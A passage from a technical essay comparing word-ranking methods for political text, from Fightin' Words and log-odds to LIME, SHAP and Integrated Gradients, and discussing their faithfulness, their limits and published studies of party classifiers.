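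Ratios have the opposite fault. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words, and the log-odds ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two parties' odds. It is zero when both parties use the word at the same rate. The odds of the stem "babi" (baby, babies) were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which makes sense, but the odds of "April" were 7.4 times as high. If words that only one party used count as infinitely partisan, the top Democratic stem is "bankruptci". It was connected to abortion because a Democrat wanted to stop clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to escape fines, but few people would call it central to the debate.

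The Fightin' Words score divides the log-odds ratio by its standard error, so a word needs both a clear difference and enough uses to rank high. For parties A and B, let y be a party's count of the word and n its total number of words. Let α be a small amount added to each count, and α₀ the sum of these amounts over the vocabulary. Then

δ = ln[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

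z ≈ δ / √(1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α))

In an invented example, each party speaks 100,000 words, the vocabulary has 10,000 words, and α is 0.5 for each of them.

| Word | Uses by A and B | Difference in uses | Log-odds ratio | Fightin' Words z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 and 5,850 | 150 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| taxes | 300 and 200 | 100 | 0.41 | 4.4 |
| lighthouse | 5 and 0 | 5 | 2.40 | 1.6 |

"The" has the largest difference, "lighthouse" has the largest log-odds ratio, and "taxes" has the largest z-score. Only the z-score for "taxes" passes 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

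In the abortion debate, this score ranked words about the baby and the procedure highly for Republicans, and words about the woman and her right to choose highly for Democrats. Some function words remained, including "the" and "of", so Monroe and colleagues replaced the equal α with one proportional to each word's frequency in Senate speech on all topics. This works as if each party had also spoken 500 words of ordinary Senate language every day. It adds many uses of "the" to both parties' speech, which pulls the word's score towards zero, but very few uses of "infant". In the Republican top 20, the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be". A stop-word list would have removed the function words too, but it would also have removed "her", which Monroe and colleagues consider political in this debate.

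The z-score formula treats every use of a word as a separate draw, so a senator who repeats "lighthouse" 50 times in one speech provides 50 pieces of evidence. A few very talkative members will therefore make the scores look more certain than they are.

Monroe and colleagues also argue against using a classifier to rank political words, because a senator's party influences word choice rather than the reverse, and the party is already known. They therefore model the probability of a word given the party, while a classifier estimates the probability of a party given the text. The two approaches can rank words differently even when both are calculated correctly. For example, the interchangeable slogans "work pays" and "fair start" would get the same high Fightin' Words score, but a classifier may rely on only one of them.

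### Trump, Biden and three ways of ranking their words

In the draft paper *Learning from Machines*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2022) compared log-odds and Fightin' Words with the word weights of a neural classifier. The texts were Facebook advertisements that volunteers collected through a browser plugin, 527 by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and 829 by Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained to guess which candidate each advertisement came from.

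The weights came from Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank text of padding tokens to the real text. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each token, then it adds up these measurements. It deletes no words, so it is not a perturbation method like LIME or KernelSHAP, and the results do not show how those two would have done.

The table gives the rank correlations, ignoring their signs, and how many words two methods' top-ten lists share across all four candidates, out of 40.

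| Methods compared | Rank correlation | Shared top-ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and Fightin' Words | 0.86 | 7 |
| Log-odds and gradient weights | 0.18 to 0.41 | 8 |
| Fightin' Words and gradient weights | 0.24 to 0.35 | 12 |

The two count-based methods' word rankings correlate closely with each other but less with the neural classifier's. But the Fightin' Words lists share more words with the classifier's lists than with the log-odds lists. The correlation includes the many words that nobody would include in a published list. Jacobs-Harukawa also excluded words that only one candidate used from the log-odds and gradient lists, but not from the Fightin' Words lists, which affects the overlap.

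The lists for Biden and Trump, in order, show what these numbers mean in practice.

| Method | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Donald, Bernie, beat, defeat, chip | pm, match, rally, official, love |
| Fightin' Words | Joe, Donald, Biden, can, but | President, my, official, american, America |
| Gradient weights | Joe, Donald, Barack, Biden, vision | watch, Saturday, huge, official, real |

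Only "Donald" for Biden and "official" for Trump appear in all three lists. Names also account for much of the agreement elsewhere. Six of the 12 words that the Fightin' Words and gradient lists share are parts of candidates' names. Any reasonable method should find those, so they are weak evidence that the methods agree on political language.

Jacobs-Harukawa finds that the three rankings agree more on themes than on individual words. In all three, Trump's advertisements favour words of legitimacy and grandeur, such as "official", "great", "huge" and "real". The theme may be real, but a reader who knows how Trump talks will easily find it in almost any list of his words.

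A stricter measure of overlap counts a shared word only if both methods give it the same rank, or only if both assign it to the same party. For "left" and "right" lists, agreement on the party matters more, because assigning a word to opposite sides is a much worse disagreement than leaving it off one list.

### "Defeat" and the choice of opponents

One Biden advertisement asked supporters for $5 to help "defeat Donald Trump and Republicans down the ballot". In the classifier that distinguished Biden from Trump, "defeat" had a high positive weight for Biden. Jacobs-Harukawa then trained another classifier on 3,165 advertisements by eleven Democrats who had run for president. In that classifier, "defeat" had a negative weight for Biden in the same advertisement.

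A different set of opponents can explain such a change. Every Democrat had reason to call for Trump's defeat, so the word "defeat" could help distinguish a Democrat from Trump. Against other Democrats, it could easily stop being distinctive or point to a different candidate. On average, the gradient weights ranked "defeat" sixth among the words for Amy Klobuchar.

However, Fightin' Words, which compares word counts, ranked "defeat" fifth for Biden among the same eleven Democrats, so he used it unusually often. The negative weight therefore describes how one classifier treated the word in one advertisement, and is poor evidence that Biden avoided it. The classifier may already have had most of its evidence for Biden from other words in the text, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

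The importance of other words depends on the comparison too. "Donation" was a strong sign of Sanders when the alternative was Warren, but not when it was any of ten other Democrats. "Wealthy" pointed to both Sanders and Warren in the larger group, but did not help tell them apart.

Similarly, in the Senate speeches on abortion, "mother" was one of the strongest Republican words. But when Monroe and colleagues compared female and male Democrats, the most prominent difference was whether they spoke of a woman or a mother. The period also matters. In debates on judicial nominations, "vote" was a Democratic word under President Clinton, when Republicans were blocking his nominees, and became a Republican word under President Bush, when Democrats did the blocking. Readers need to know the comparison group and the years to interpret a list of "Biden words" or "Republican words".

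### Two explainers on the same classifier

Explanation methods are easier to compare when they explain the same classifier. In *Pluralistic Recommendation in News*, Ferragina, Bellomo and colleagues applied both LIME and Integrated Gradients to a multilingual BERT model that sorted European news articles into six political leanings. They gave each article its outlet's label, and averaged each word's weights over the articles the model assigned to each class.

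Integrated Gradients and LIME had no top-three words in common in any of the six classes. For the liberal class, Integrated Gradients gave "Cap", "Kyle" and "Mario", while LIME gave "ROZZANO", "SASSARI" and "WIEN" (two Italian towns and Vienna).

When the researchers read the explanations of single articles outlet by outlet, however, they found that both methods highlighted the same clues to the outlet, including outlet names in capital letters, the "GETTY" photo credit in the *Daily Express* and a subscription notice at the start of *Daily Mirror* articles. Removing the notice lowered accuracy on the *Mirror* articles by about 62 percentage points. The classifier had largely learned to recognise outlets. It was right for 92.8% of articles from outlets in its training data but only 32.5% of articles from new ones.

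So the methods agreed on the most important flaw, and averaging probably caused much of their apparent disagreement. Averages favour rare words, and LIME's top three words for the conservative class occurred in only 0.2% of the articles. Three words per class is also a very small sample of what either method found. Ferragina and colleagues learned more about the classifier by looking beyond the averaged lists.

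Even two versions of LIME can pick different words. *An Integrated Approach for Political Bias Prediction and Explanation* (Devatine, Muller and Braud, 2023) trained a classifier to label US news articles as left, centre or right. Ordinary LIME deleted words anywhere in the article. A two-level version first deleted segments, each roughly the size of a clause, and kept the ten with the largest effects. It then deleted single words only within those ten segments.

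The researchers combined the weights from 100 articles into a list of words for each class. Of the top ten words, ordinary LIME and the two-level version shared two for the left, three for the centre and four for the right. The shared words for the left were "barack" and "percent". Ordinary LIME's list for the left also included "after" and "with", while the two-level list included "columnist" and "contrarian". "Media" topped the two-level list for the left but was also on both lists for the right.

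Some evidence suggests that ordinary LIME is worse than the two-level version on these articles. They averaged more than 1,200 tokens, which makes it hard for ordinary LIME to fit a good surrogate even with 10,000 copies. Devatine and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words and measured the classifier's remaining performance, where a lower score means that the classifier relied more on the masked words. Ordinary LIME scored 45.8, hardly better than a random ranking at 47.5, while the two-level version scored 36.4. Since ordinary LIME did about as well as chance, I see little reason to worry that the two versions disagree.

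Another version of LIME could delete only discourse markers, words such as "however" that connect or comment on statements. Its lists included "absolutely" and "maybe" for the left, and "however" and "obviously" for the right. "Only" was on its list for the left but on ordinary LIME's list for the right. Limiting which words LIME can delete also changes the context in which it measures their effects, because all the other words stay in the text.

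### Studies that change the model and the method together

Most comparisons are harder to interpret because the two rankings come from different models. Evkoski and Pollak (2023), in *XAI in Computational Linguistics*, used 2,974 speeches that mentioned migration to predict whether members of the Slovenian parliament were on the left or the right. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which has a readable coefficient for each word or phrase, and SloBERTa, a Slovenian BERT-type model. The SVM classified 91% of speeches correctly and SloBERTa 88%.

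The word "grims" was one of the strongest signs of the left in the SVM. Branko Grims is a right-wing politician who strongly opposes immigration. He was the most active speaker on the topic, and the left kept mentioning him. A reader who took the list as a description of left-wing politicians would wrongly place him on the left. The abbreviation "SDS", for a conservative party, also pointed to the left, while the party's full name pointed to the right. Left-wing members often used the abbreviation, whereas the right emphasised its own parties' names.

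"Grims" was not among the top words that SHAP found for SloBERTa. SHAP's list for the left instead included "presiding", "thank you" and "jokes". The SVM and SHAP lists both contained forms of "Slovenian" for the right and a form of "united" for the left. The SVM lists also had "refugee" on the left and "illegal migrant" on the right, a contrast missing from the SHAP lists.

The difference could come from almost any part of the procedure:

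- The SVM used dictionary forms and phrases of up to three words, while SHAP scored single tokens.
- The researchers removed stop words and anything found in more than 35% of speeches before training the SVM, which took out much of the parliamentary procedure. SloBERTa received the unedited text.
- SloBERTa used only the first 512 tokens of each speech, and more than 60% of speeches were longer. Openings are where speakers thank the chair.
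- An SVM coefficient applies to every speech, but Evkoski and Pollak ranked the SHAP values by each token's most extreme value in any speech. One unusual speech is enough to put a token at the top.

They chose extreme values because totals favoured stop words, and left averages for later work. Using extreme values makes the two lists very hard to compare, since a word with a moderate effect in hundreds of speeches could rank below one with a large effect in a single speech.

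Ghosh did the reverse and used one method, SHAP, on two models that detect biased news sentences. The models' top words differed, but emotional and judgmental words dominated the top 100 for both. Even so, one model wrongly flagged 15.6% of unbiased sentences and the other 5.7%. SHAP values were on average larger for these false alarms than for correct detections in the first model, but smaller in the second. This comparison rests on only 37 and 12 false alarms, so the pattern may not hold in a larger sample.

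A change in what a test measures can look like a disagreement, as a recent study of genre rather than party shows. In *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, Reyes (2026) trained a logistic regression on counts of grammatical features and a BERT model on the text itself. The features included interjections, discourse markers and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "globalisation"). He then added up the SHAP values of BERT's tokens by feature. He also trained a second BERT model on texts with names, dates and similar details replaced by placeholders. The table gives each feature's p-value, with values below 0.05 counted as significant.

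| Feature | Logistic regression | SHAP, original text | SHAP, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interjections | < 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.277 |
| Nominalisations | 0.027 | < 0.001 | 0.516 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.324 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Discourse markers | 0.678 | < 0.001 | 0.971 |

Interjections were by far the strongest feature in the logistic regression but the weakest of the four in the first SHAP column. Discourse markers had no detectable effect in the regression but were the strongest feature in that SHAP column.

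The columns measure different things, though. The logistic regression tests whether a text with more interjections is more likely to be an interview. The SHAP test compares the average size of the weights in speeches and interviews, regardless of direction. If BERT relied heavily on pronouns in both genres, the SHAP test might find no difference. The high p-values in the last column therefore don't show that the second BERT model did not use these features. Its accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 98.1% for the first model. Reyes suggests that it relied on more abstract cues that his list of features did not capture.

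### Does disagreement mean that a method is wrong?

If two methods estimate the same number and get different answers, at least one is wrong. Two KernelSHAP runs that disagree on the same speech would be an example, and estimation error probably also explains much of the gap between the two versions of LIME on long news articles. In such cases, more copies, shorter texts or a better way of choosing copies should bring the results closer together.

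If the methods estimate different quantities, more computation won't make them agree, as the exact scores for the "cut taxes" classifier showed. Fightin' Words describes what politicians say, while LIME describes how a classifier's output changes when words are removed. A low correlation between them isn't a mistake, just as the most common symptoms of a disease can differ from the ones a doctor uses to diagnose it. I think the difference in what the methods measure explains much of the gap in the campaign study, although noise may explain some of it too.

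The possible contribution of noise can be estimated. If a method's rankings from two separate runs correlate at r₁, and another method's at r₂, then random variation alone limits the expected correlation between the two methods to roughly

√(r₁ × r₂)

Counts from a fixed set of texts are the same every time, so their r is 1. For the 100 most accurate French news classifiers, the correlations between explanations were 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. If the campaign classifier's weights varied as much with retraining, we would expect their correlation with any count-based ranking to be at most about 0.39 or 0.65. The actual maximum is probably higher, because Jacobs-Harukawa averaged the weights over many advertisements. A correlation of 0.35 is weaker evidence that the methods disagree if the expected maximum is 0.65 instead of 1.

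A fair comparison would therefore use the same classifier, texts and word units for both methods, summarise their scores in the same way, and report how consistent each method's results are when it is repeated. None of the comparisons on political text described here did all of this.

Fightin' Words is a reasonable place to start for learning how two parties speak, because it is quick and has no classifier to misinterpret. A count-based list can't be used on its own to audit a classifier, but it is still worth running both kinds of method. A word that ranks high in the counts but has no effect on the classifier may be redundant with other words. A word that ranks low in the counts but does affect the classifier may be a rare but strong sign of party, or an artefact of the explanation method.

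Jacobs-Harukawa argues that if different methods give similar results, the researcher can be certain that the pattern is in the data and not an artefact of the method. Agreement makes an artefact less likely, but "certain" is too strong when the methods share the same texts and, in some cases, the same classifier. Agreement also doesn't show that the pattern is political. LIME and Integrated Gradients both correctly identified "GETTY" as a word that affected the European news classifier, but it was only a photo credit.

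## Can a repeatable ranking still misdescribe the classifier?

Ranking each speech's words alphabetically would give the same list on every run and after every retraining, but the list would contain no information about the classifier. LIME and SHAP rankings are much more informative because their scores come from the classifier's outputs. Still, larger samples, fixed settings and averages over retrained models only make a ranking repeatable. Several objections apply even to a ranking with no noise.

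### The classifier never learned from broken text

A party classifier learns from complete speeches, but LIME runs it on copies of a speech with about half the distinct words removed, such as "government pensions because tomorrow". These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The classifier still returns a probability, as it does for any string of tokens, but nothing in the training data determined what that probability should be.

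*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose a researcher trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation compares the probability for the word with the probability for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The probability for the mask token depends largely on BERT's original weights, the random seed and the training settings. Averaging over many seeds would make that probability stable, but it would still not come from the dictionary.

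Readers expect a word weight to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. Hase and colleagues therefore call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Hase and colleagues argue that if the probability falls when a researcher removes a word from the input to a fixed classifier, the removal caused the fall. They reject an older objection that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. Their argument is also the best defence of LIME, since its weights do describe how the classifier responds to deletions. The weights mislead only when a reader takes them as an account of how the classifier handles complete speeches, which is how most people read a list of party words.

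How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were less foreign to the model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed tokens with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting the tokens, as LIME does by default, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

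### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues recommend training the classifier on altered texts as well as the originals. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice between deleting and masking tokens hardly mattered any more.

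For someone building a new party classifier, this precaution has only a small downside, although 0.7 points is not always negligible. In the Swedish study, BERT beat logistic regression by only 1.5 points. The precaution doesn't help with auditing a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier. Training a classifier to guess the party from a twentieth of a speech might also make it rely more on single telling words. Hase and colleagues do not claim that their training removes every influence of the seed.

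### Filling the gaps with a language model

Another remedy makes the copies more natural without changing the classifier. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) choose which words of a text to keep unchanged and have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps with new words. The new words are meant to preserve the predicted label in half of the 20 copies and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. A linear surrogate then gives each original word a weight, as in ordinary LIME.

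These copies are fluent, but the weights no longer mean the same thing. Because the language model replaces each missing word, the weight of "taxes" compares it with its replacements rather than with its absence. Replacing "taxes" with "levies" might hardly change the probability, while replacing it with "wages" might change it a lot.

To push a text towards another label, the language model also needs some information about which words mark that label. Mihaila and colleagues favour masking words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and forbid synonyms as replacements when the label is supposed to change. With a party classifier, the weights could reflect the language model's own associations with left-wing and right-wing speech.

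Filling the gaps does not guarantee familiar text either. Hase and colleagues also averaged the classifier's predictions over words that a language model such as BERT proposed for the gaps. This regularly lowered accuracy by over ten points more than the best masking method did. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since a classifier should change its answer if "brilliant" becomes "dull".

*Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, rather than replacing words, and measures how much noise the prediction withstands. This requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work on a black-box model.

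### "Not", irony and quotation

Even if every copy were natural, a single number per word could not express how words combine. Take an invented classifier that gives a conservative party a probability of 0.50 by default, 0.20 if the speaker wants to raise taxes and 0.80 if the speaker refuses to. For the sentence "we will not raise taxes", suppose only two of the words affect its output:

| Words left in the copy | Probability |
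|---|---|
| neither "not" nor "taxes" | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.50 |
| "taxes" only | 0.20 |
| both | 0.80 |

Adding "taxes" first lowers the probability by 0.30, and adding it after "not" raises it by 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0. The value for "not" is 0.30. LIME gives the same two weights if it counts every possible perturbed copy of the text equally. The classifier responds only to the speaker's position on taxes, yet "taxes" gets a weight of zero and "not", a stop word, ranks first. If a researcher then drops stop words, no word with a nonzero weight remains.

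Scoring pairs of words would help. The interaction between "not" and "taxes" is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.60, which correctly shows that the combination matters. But a speech with 300 distinct words has 44,850 pairs, and many effects involve more than two words. A member may quote an opponent for three sentences and then dismiss the whole quotation with "what nonsense". A passage may also be ironic without any particular word signalling it.

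The Austrian parliament study is a useful test of this objection because it includes both a word-count model and BERT. The word-count model assigned a Social Democrat's speeches in favour of immigration to right-wing parties. This is a weakness of the classifier, not of word weights. The model treated "immigration" as a sign of the right, so listing it as a right-wing word would have described the model correctly, though not the speaker.

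BERT is harder to summarise in a word list. Sulollari and colleagues discuss Claudia Schmied, a Social Democratic education minister in a coalition with the centre-right People's Party. She gave two speeches of similar length about all-day childcare. BERT assigned the one that stressed parents' freedom of choice to the People's Party, and the one that presented childcare as a way to reduce inequality to the Social Democrats. A local explanation could give "childcare" a different weight in each speech, but a party's word list merges the two. Words such as "freedom" and "inequality" might still be enough to separate these speeches, and then a list would work quite well.

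Sulollari and colleagues tried to explain BERT's predictions using SHAP and a gradient-based method called Discretized Integrated Gradients. They report that both "failed to provide meaningful insights". They mention this only briefly, as work outside the main scope of their paper, and do not show the scores, so it is weak evidence about SHAP in general.

One possible reason for the failure is that SHAP explains single speeches, and this classifier is much less reliable on those than on a member's combined speeches. Its F1 score for Social Democrats was 0.62 on single speeches of more than 30 tokens. Another possible reason is that BERT responds to style, such as a habit of asking questions or citing figures. The signs of such a habit could be spread over hundreds of words, each with a tiny weight.

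### What the impossibility theorem says

The third objection is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who knows only a feature's score can work out how the model responds to that feature. For example, would the probability rise or fall if the speaker used "taxes" slightly more often? Their theorem has three conditions:

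- **The method is complete and linear.** Completeness is the efficiency axiom of Shapley values, with the model's average output on a comparison dataset in place of its output for the empty text. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
- **The feature varies continuously around its current value.** Some of the comparison data must also lie outside the small range that the question is about.
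- **The set of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in either of the two ways within that range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a rule uses the scores to decide between "rises" and "falls". Let its specificity be its guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises, and its sensitivity its guaranteed chance when the output falls. "Guaranteed" means the lowest value over all the possible models. The theorem states that

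specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. Suppose a speech uses "taxes" five times per thousand words and the model outputs 0.60 for it. Half of the comparison speeches also use the word at that rate, and half use it 20 times per thousand words. Because the word is the only feature, completeness requires its SHAP value to equal 0.60 minus the average output for the comparison speeches.

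| Output just above five uses | Output at 20 uses | Average output | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| falls | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| rises | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| falls | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The SHAP value depends on what the model does at 20 uses of "taxes", but the question is about what it does near five. In a rich set of models, the two can vary independently, so every score is compatible with both answers. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model that depends on "taxes" alone gives the word the same score as if it were the only feature.

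Increasing a feature with a positive score therefore may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it. This result applies to a single fixed model, whereas the result by Caraker and colleagues concerns retraining.

The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores might do better on trained models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They used the scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

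### What escapes the theorem

LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but that does not prove LIME is reliable. Its better results on tables may not carry over to speeches, because Bilodeau and colleagues used a version that adds a little random noise to each number. This changes the original much less than deleting half the words in a speech does.

This limitation doesn't apply to linear models either, as expected given that LIME also has guarantees for them. It also doesn't apply to questions about extremely small changes, which can be answered directly from the model's gradient.

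Word presence is a more important exception for political lists. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but word presence has only two. The only possible change to a word in the speech is to delete it, and one extra query to the classifier shows the exact effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying more generally. Suppose a model's output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, and someone wants to detect an effect of size ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Their test never raises a false alarm, and with n queries it detects the effect with a probability of at least

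1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change at once, and ten features need roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity above 90%. So direct querying suits a specific question about one word or phrase, but it isn't feasible for ranking a speech's full vocabulary.

### Features that are only true or false

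Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, cover the two-valued case that the theorem leaves out. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction, and they construct functions for which exact Shapley values contradict this definition.

One of their functions, put in terms of words, returns 1 if a text contains "budget" and exactly two of "taxes", "welfare" and "pensions". A text with all four words gets 0. It would get 0 even without "budget", because all three topic words are present, so "budget" is irrelevant by their definition. But "budget" gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each. These figures treat any word that is not held fixed as equally likely to be present or absent. If those words are deleted instead, as is usual for text, the gap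 widens, with 0.25 for "budget" and −0.08 for each of the others.

This refutes Shapley values only if one accepts the definition. Deleting "taxes" changes the output to 1, but only because "budget" is there. One can reasonably say that "budget" pushes the output towards 1 and that the three topic words together cancel the push. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards, but they don't prove that trained text classifiers often resemble them. Their example is still a good reason not to read "highest Shapley value" as "the word that decided the prediction".

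### When an explanation rules nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone left possible. SHAP fails even this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth, but meets it for trees with a known maximum depth.

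The reason is that a point's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for points that share at least one exact value with it. A very deep tree can therefore produce any predictions on a finite sample, using tiny regions that avoid all those points, without changing the SHAP values.

Günther and colleagues prove that if SHAP is uninformative in this sense for one point, it stays so for any finite number of points. By that standard, building a party's word list from 2,000 explained speeches does not solve the problem. The standard is strict, because an explanation must exclude a pattern with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some patterns improbable.

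Günther and colleagues' results cover tabular data, and they leave text to future work. The proof does not carry over directly to words, because two random points with continuous features almost never share an exact value, while two speeches have the same value for thousands of words, since most of the vocabulary is absent from both.

They also point out that a dishonest developer can build a classifier that misleads such explainers, although their own results hold even when everyone is honest. They still consider these explanations reasonable aids for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. A list of party words that suggests which speeches to read next is one such aid. If someone uses the same list as proof of what BERT responds to, they also need a limit on how complicated BERT's behaviour can be, and nobody has a useful one.

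### Lists that look right

None of these problems is visible in the list. If "taxes" and "welfare" are near the top, most readers will be satisfied, whether or not the classifier used them.

An experiment on political news suggests that explanations easily persuade people. *The explanation makes sense* asked 124 people to judge whether articles leaned left, centre or right, and to rate their confidence before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Their confidence rose whether or not the label was reliable. The odds of a participant changing their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. For example, if 10% had switched after brief explanations, 25% would have switched after detailed ones.

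The explanations in this experiment were prose, so the effect may differ in size for word weights. Participants saw the label together with the explanation, and the label alone may have raised their confidence somewhat. "Reliable" meant agreement with the publisher's usual leaning, which can be wrong for a single article, so some participants may have switched for good reasons. Still, confidence that rises regardless of reliability is a poor basis for trusting an explanation.

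Researchers can make the same mistake in their benchmarks. Mihaila and colleagues describe their results for LIME-LLM on 150 texts as improvements in fidelity, but they tested it by comparing its top words with those that human annotators had marked, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Their scores also show that such a benchmark can give odd results. Each score is the probability that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so random ranking gives 0.5. On a task about ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM scored 0.598, which they report as 135% above ordinary LIME. That implies LIME scored about 0.25. Reversing LIME's ranking would have given about 0.75, well above LIME-LLM. Noise alone would have left LIME near 0.5, so its weights probably contained information that the benchmark counted in the wrong direction.

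The opposite mistake is to reject an explanation because it looks meaningless. If SHAP gave Sulollari and colleagues a list of stop words and punctuation, that list might have described their BERT model accurately. When researchers publish the lists that make political sense and mention the others in a sentence or not at all, the published lists will look more convincing than the methods justify.

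Human judgment is still useful for finding faults. People can see without a theory of faithfulness that "GETTY" should not identify a newspaper's politics, or that "Posting" should not identify an atheist. An implausible word near the top is a reason to investigate, but a list of plausible words still needs checking. A researcher who finds a list convincing could show it to colleagues with the party names swapped. If they explain the swapped list just as easily, the original list's plausibility is very weak evidence that it describes the classifier correctly.

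## How can one test whether the top words drive the predictions?

The best evidence for LIME is that it helped to find a fault in a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The classifier's 94% accuracy could not reveal this problem because the test posts had the same kind of headers as the training posts.

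If the classifier relied on headers, it should do badly on texts without them. The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier was right on only 57.3% of them, when guessing would give 50%. They then trained a second classifier after removing many of the suspect words by hand. It did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy on the posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on web pages.

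Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether other people could pick the better classifier. For each version of the experiment, they recruited 100 people online and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each person looked at six posts, with at most six highlighted words in each. People chose well in every version, and did best when LIME supplied the words and SP-LIME chose the posts. In a separate experiment, 27 people judged an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ten trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards.

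The 2016 experiments are good evidence that LIME can expose a fault that people recognise on sight. A party classifier that used "budget" as a sign of being in the majority would be much harder to catch this way, because "budget" looks like a reasonable political word. Claims about such words need tests that don't depend on whether the words look plausible.

### The surrogate's fit

LIME's weights belong to a surrogate model, so one early check is how well the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's on altered copies of the text that were not used to fit it. This check needs no labels or extra speeches. In the ELI5 tutorial, a poor fit exposed one classifier's hidden rule about text length, but the check missed that another classifier worked on parts of words, because the surrogate still fit well.

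The tutorial also shows that a surrogate can match a classifier's labels without closely matching its probabilities. When the developers changed at most three characters per copy, the two gave the same label on 99.9% of the copies, but the divergence between their probabilities was 0.71, compared with 0.02 in the successful example. Matching the label was easy because nearly every copy was still obviously about medicine.

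Label agreement therefore needs a baseline. For the message about kidney stones, the classifier gave medicine an average probability of about 92% across the altered copies. A surrogate that always predicted "medicine" would have agreed with the classifier most of the time, which makes the reported 98.6% agreement less impressive.

Even when a surrogate fits well, a different list of words may fit well too. The developers also tried a tiny decision tree as the surrogate for the same message. It used only "kidney" and "pain", yet its predictions matched the classifier's on 98.4% of the copies.

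### Deleting the top words

A more direct test is to remove the top words and run the classifier again. When the ELI5 developers removed "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" from that message, the probability of medicine fell from 99.5% to 37.6%, and Christianity became the most likely label.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses two common scores for this kind of test. With v for the classifier's probability and N for the full text,

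comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without the top words)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(the top words alone)

A good list has high comprehensiveness, meaning the predicted probability falls a lot when its words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the probability falls little when only those words are kept. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also lists a cruder test, whether removing the top word changes the label. This test misses a fall in probability from 95% to 60%, because the label stays the same.

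The two scores can disagree. Suppose a classifier starts with a probability of 0.20 for a conservative party, adds 0.40 if a speech contains both "cut" and "taxes", and adds 0.20 if it contains "pensions". A speech with all three words gets 0.80. The table compares two one-word explanations of that prediction.

| Explanation | Probability without the word | Comprehensiveness | Probability of the word alone | Sufficiency |
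|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| pensions | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

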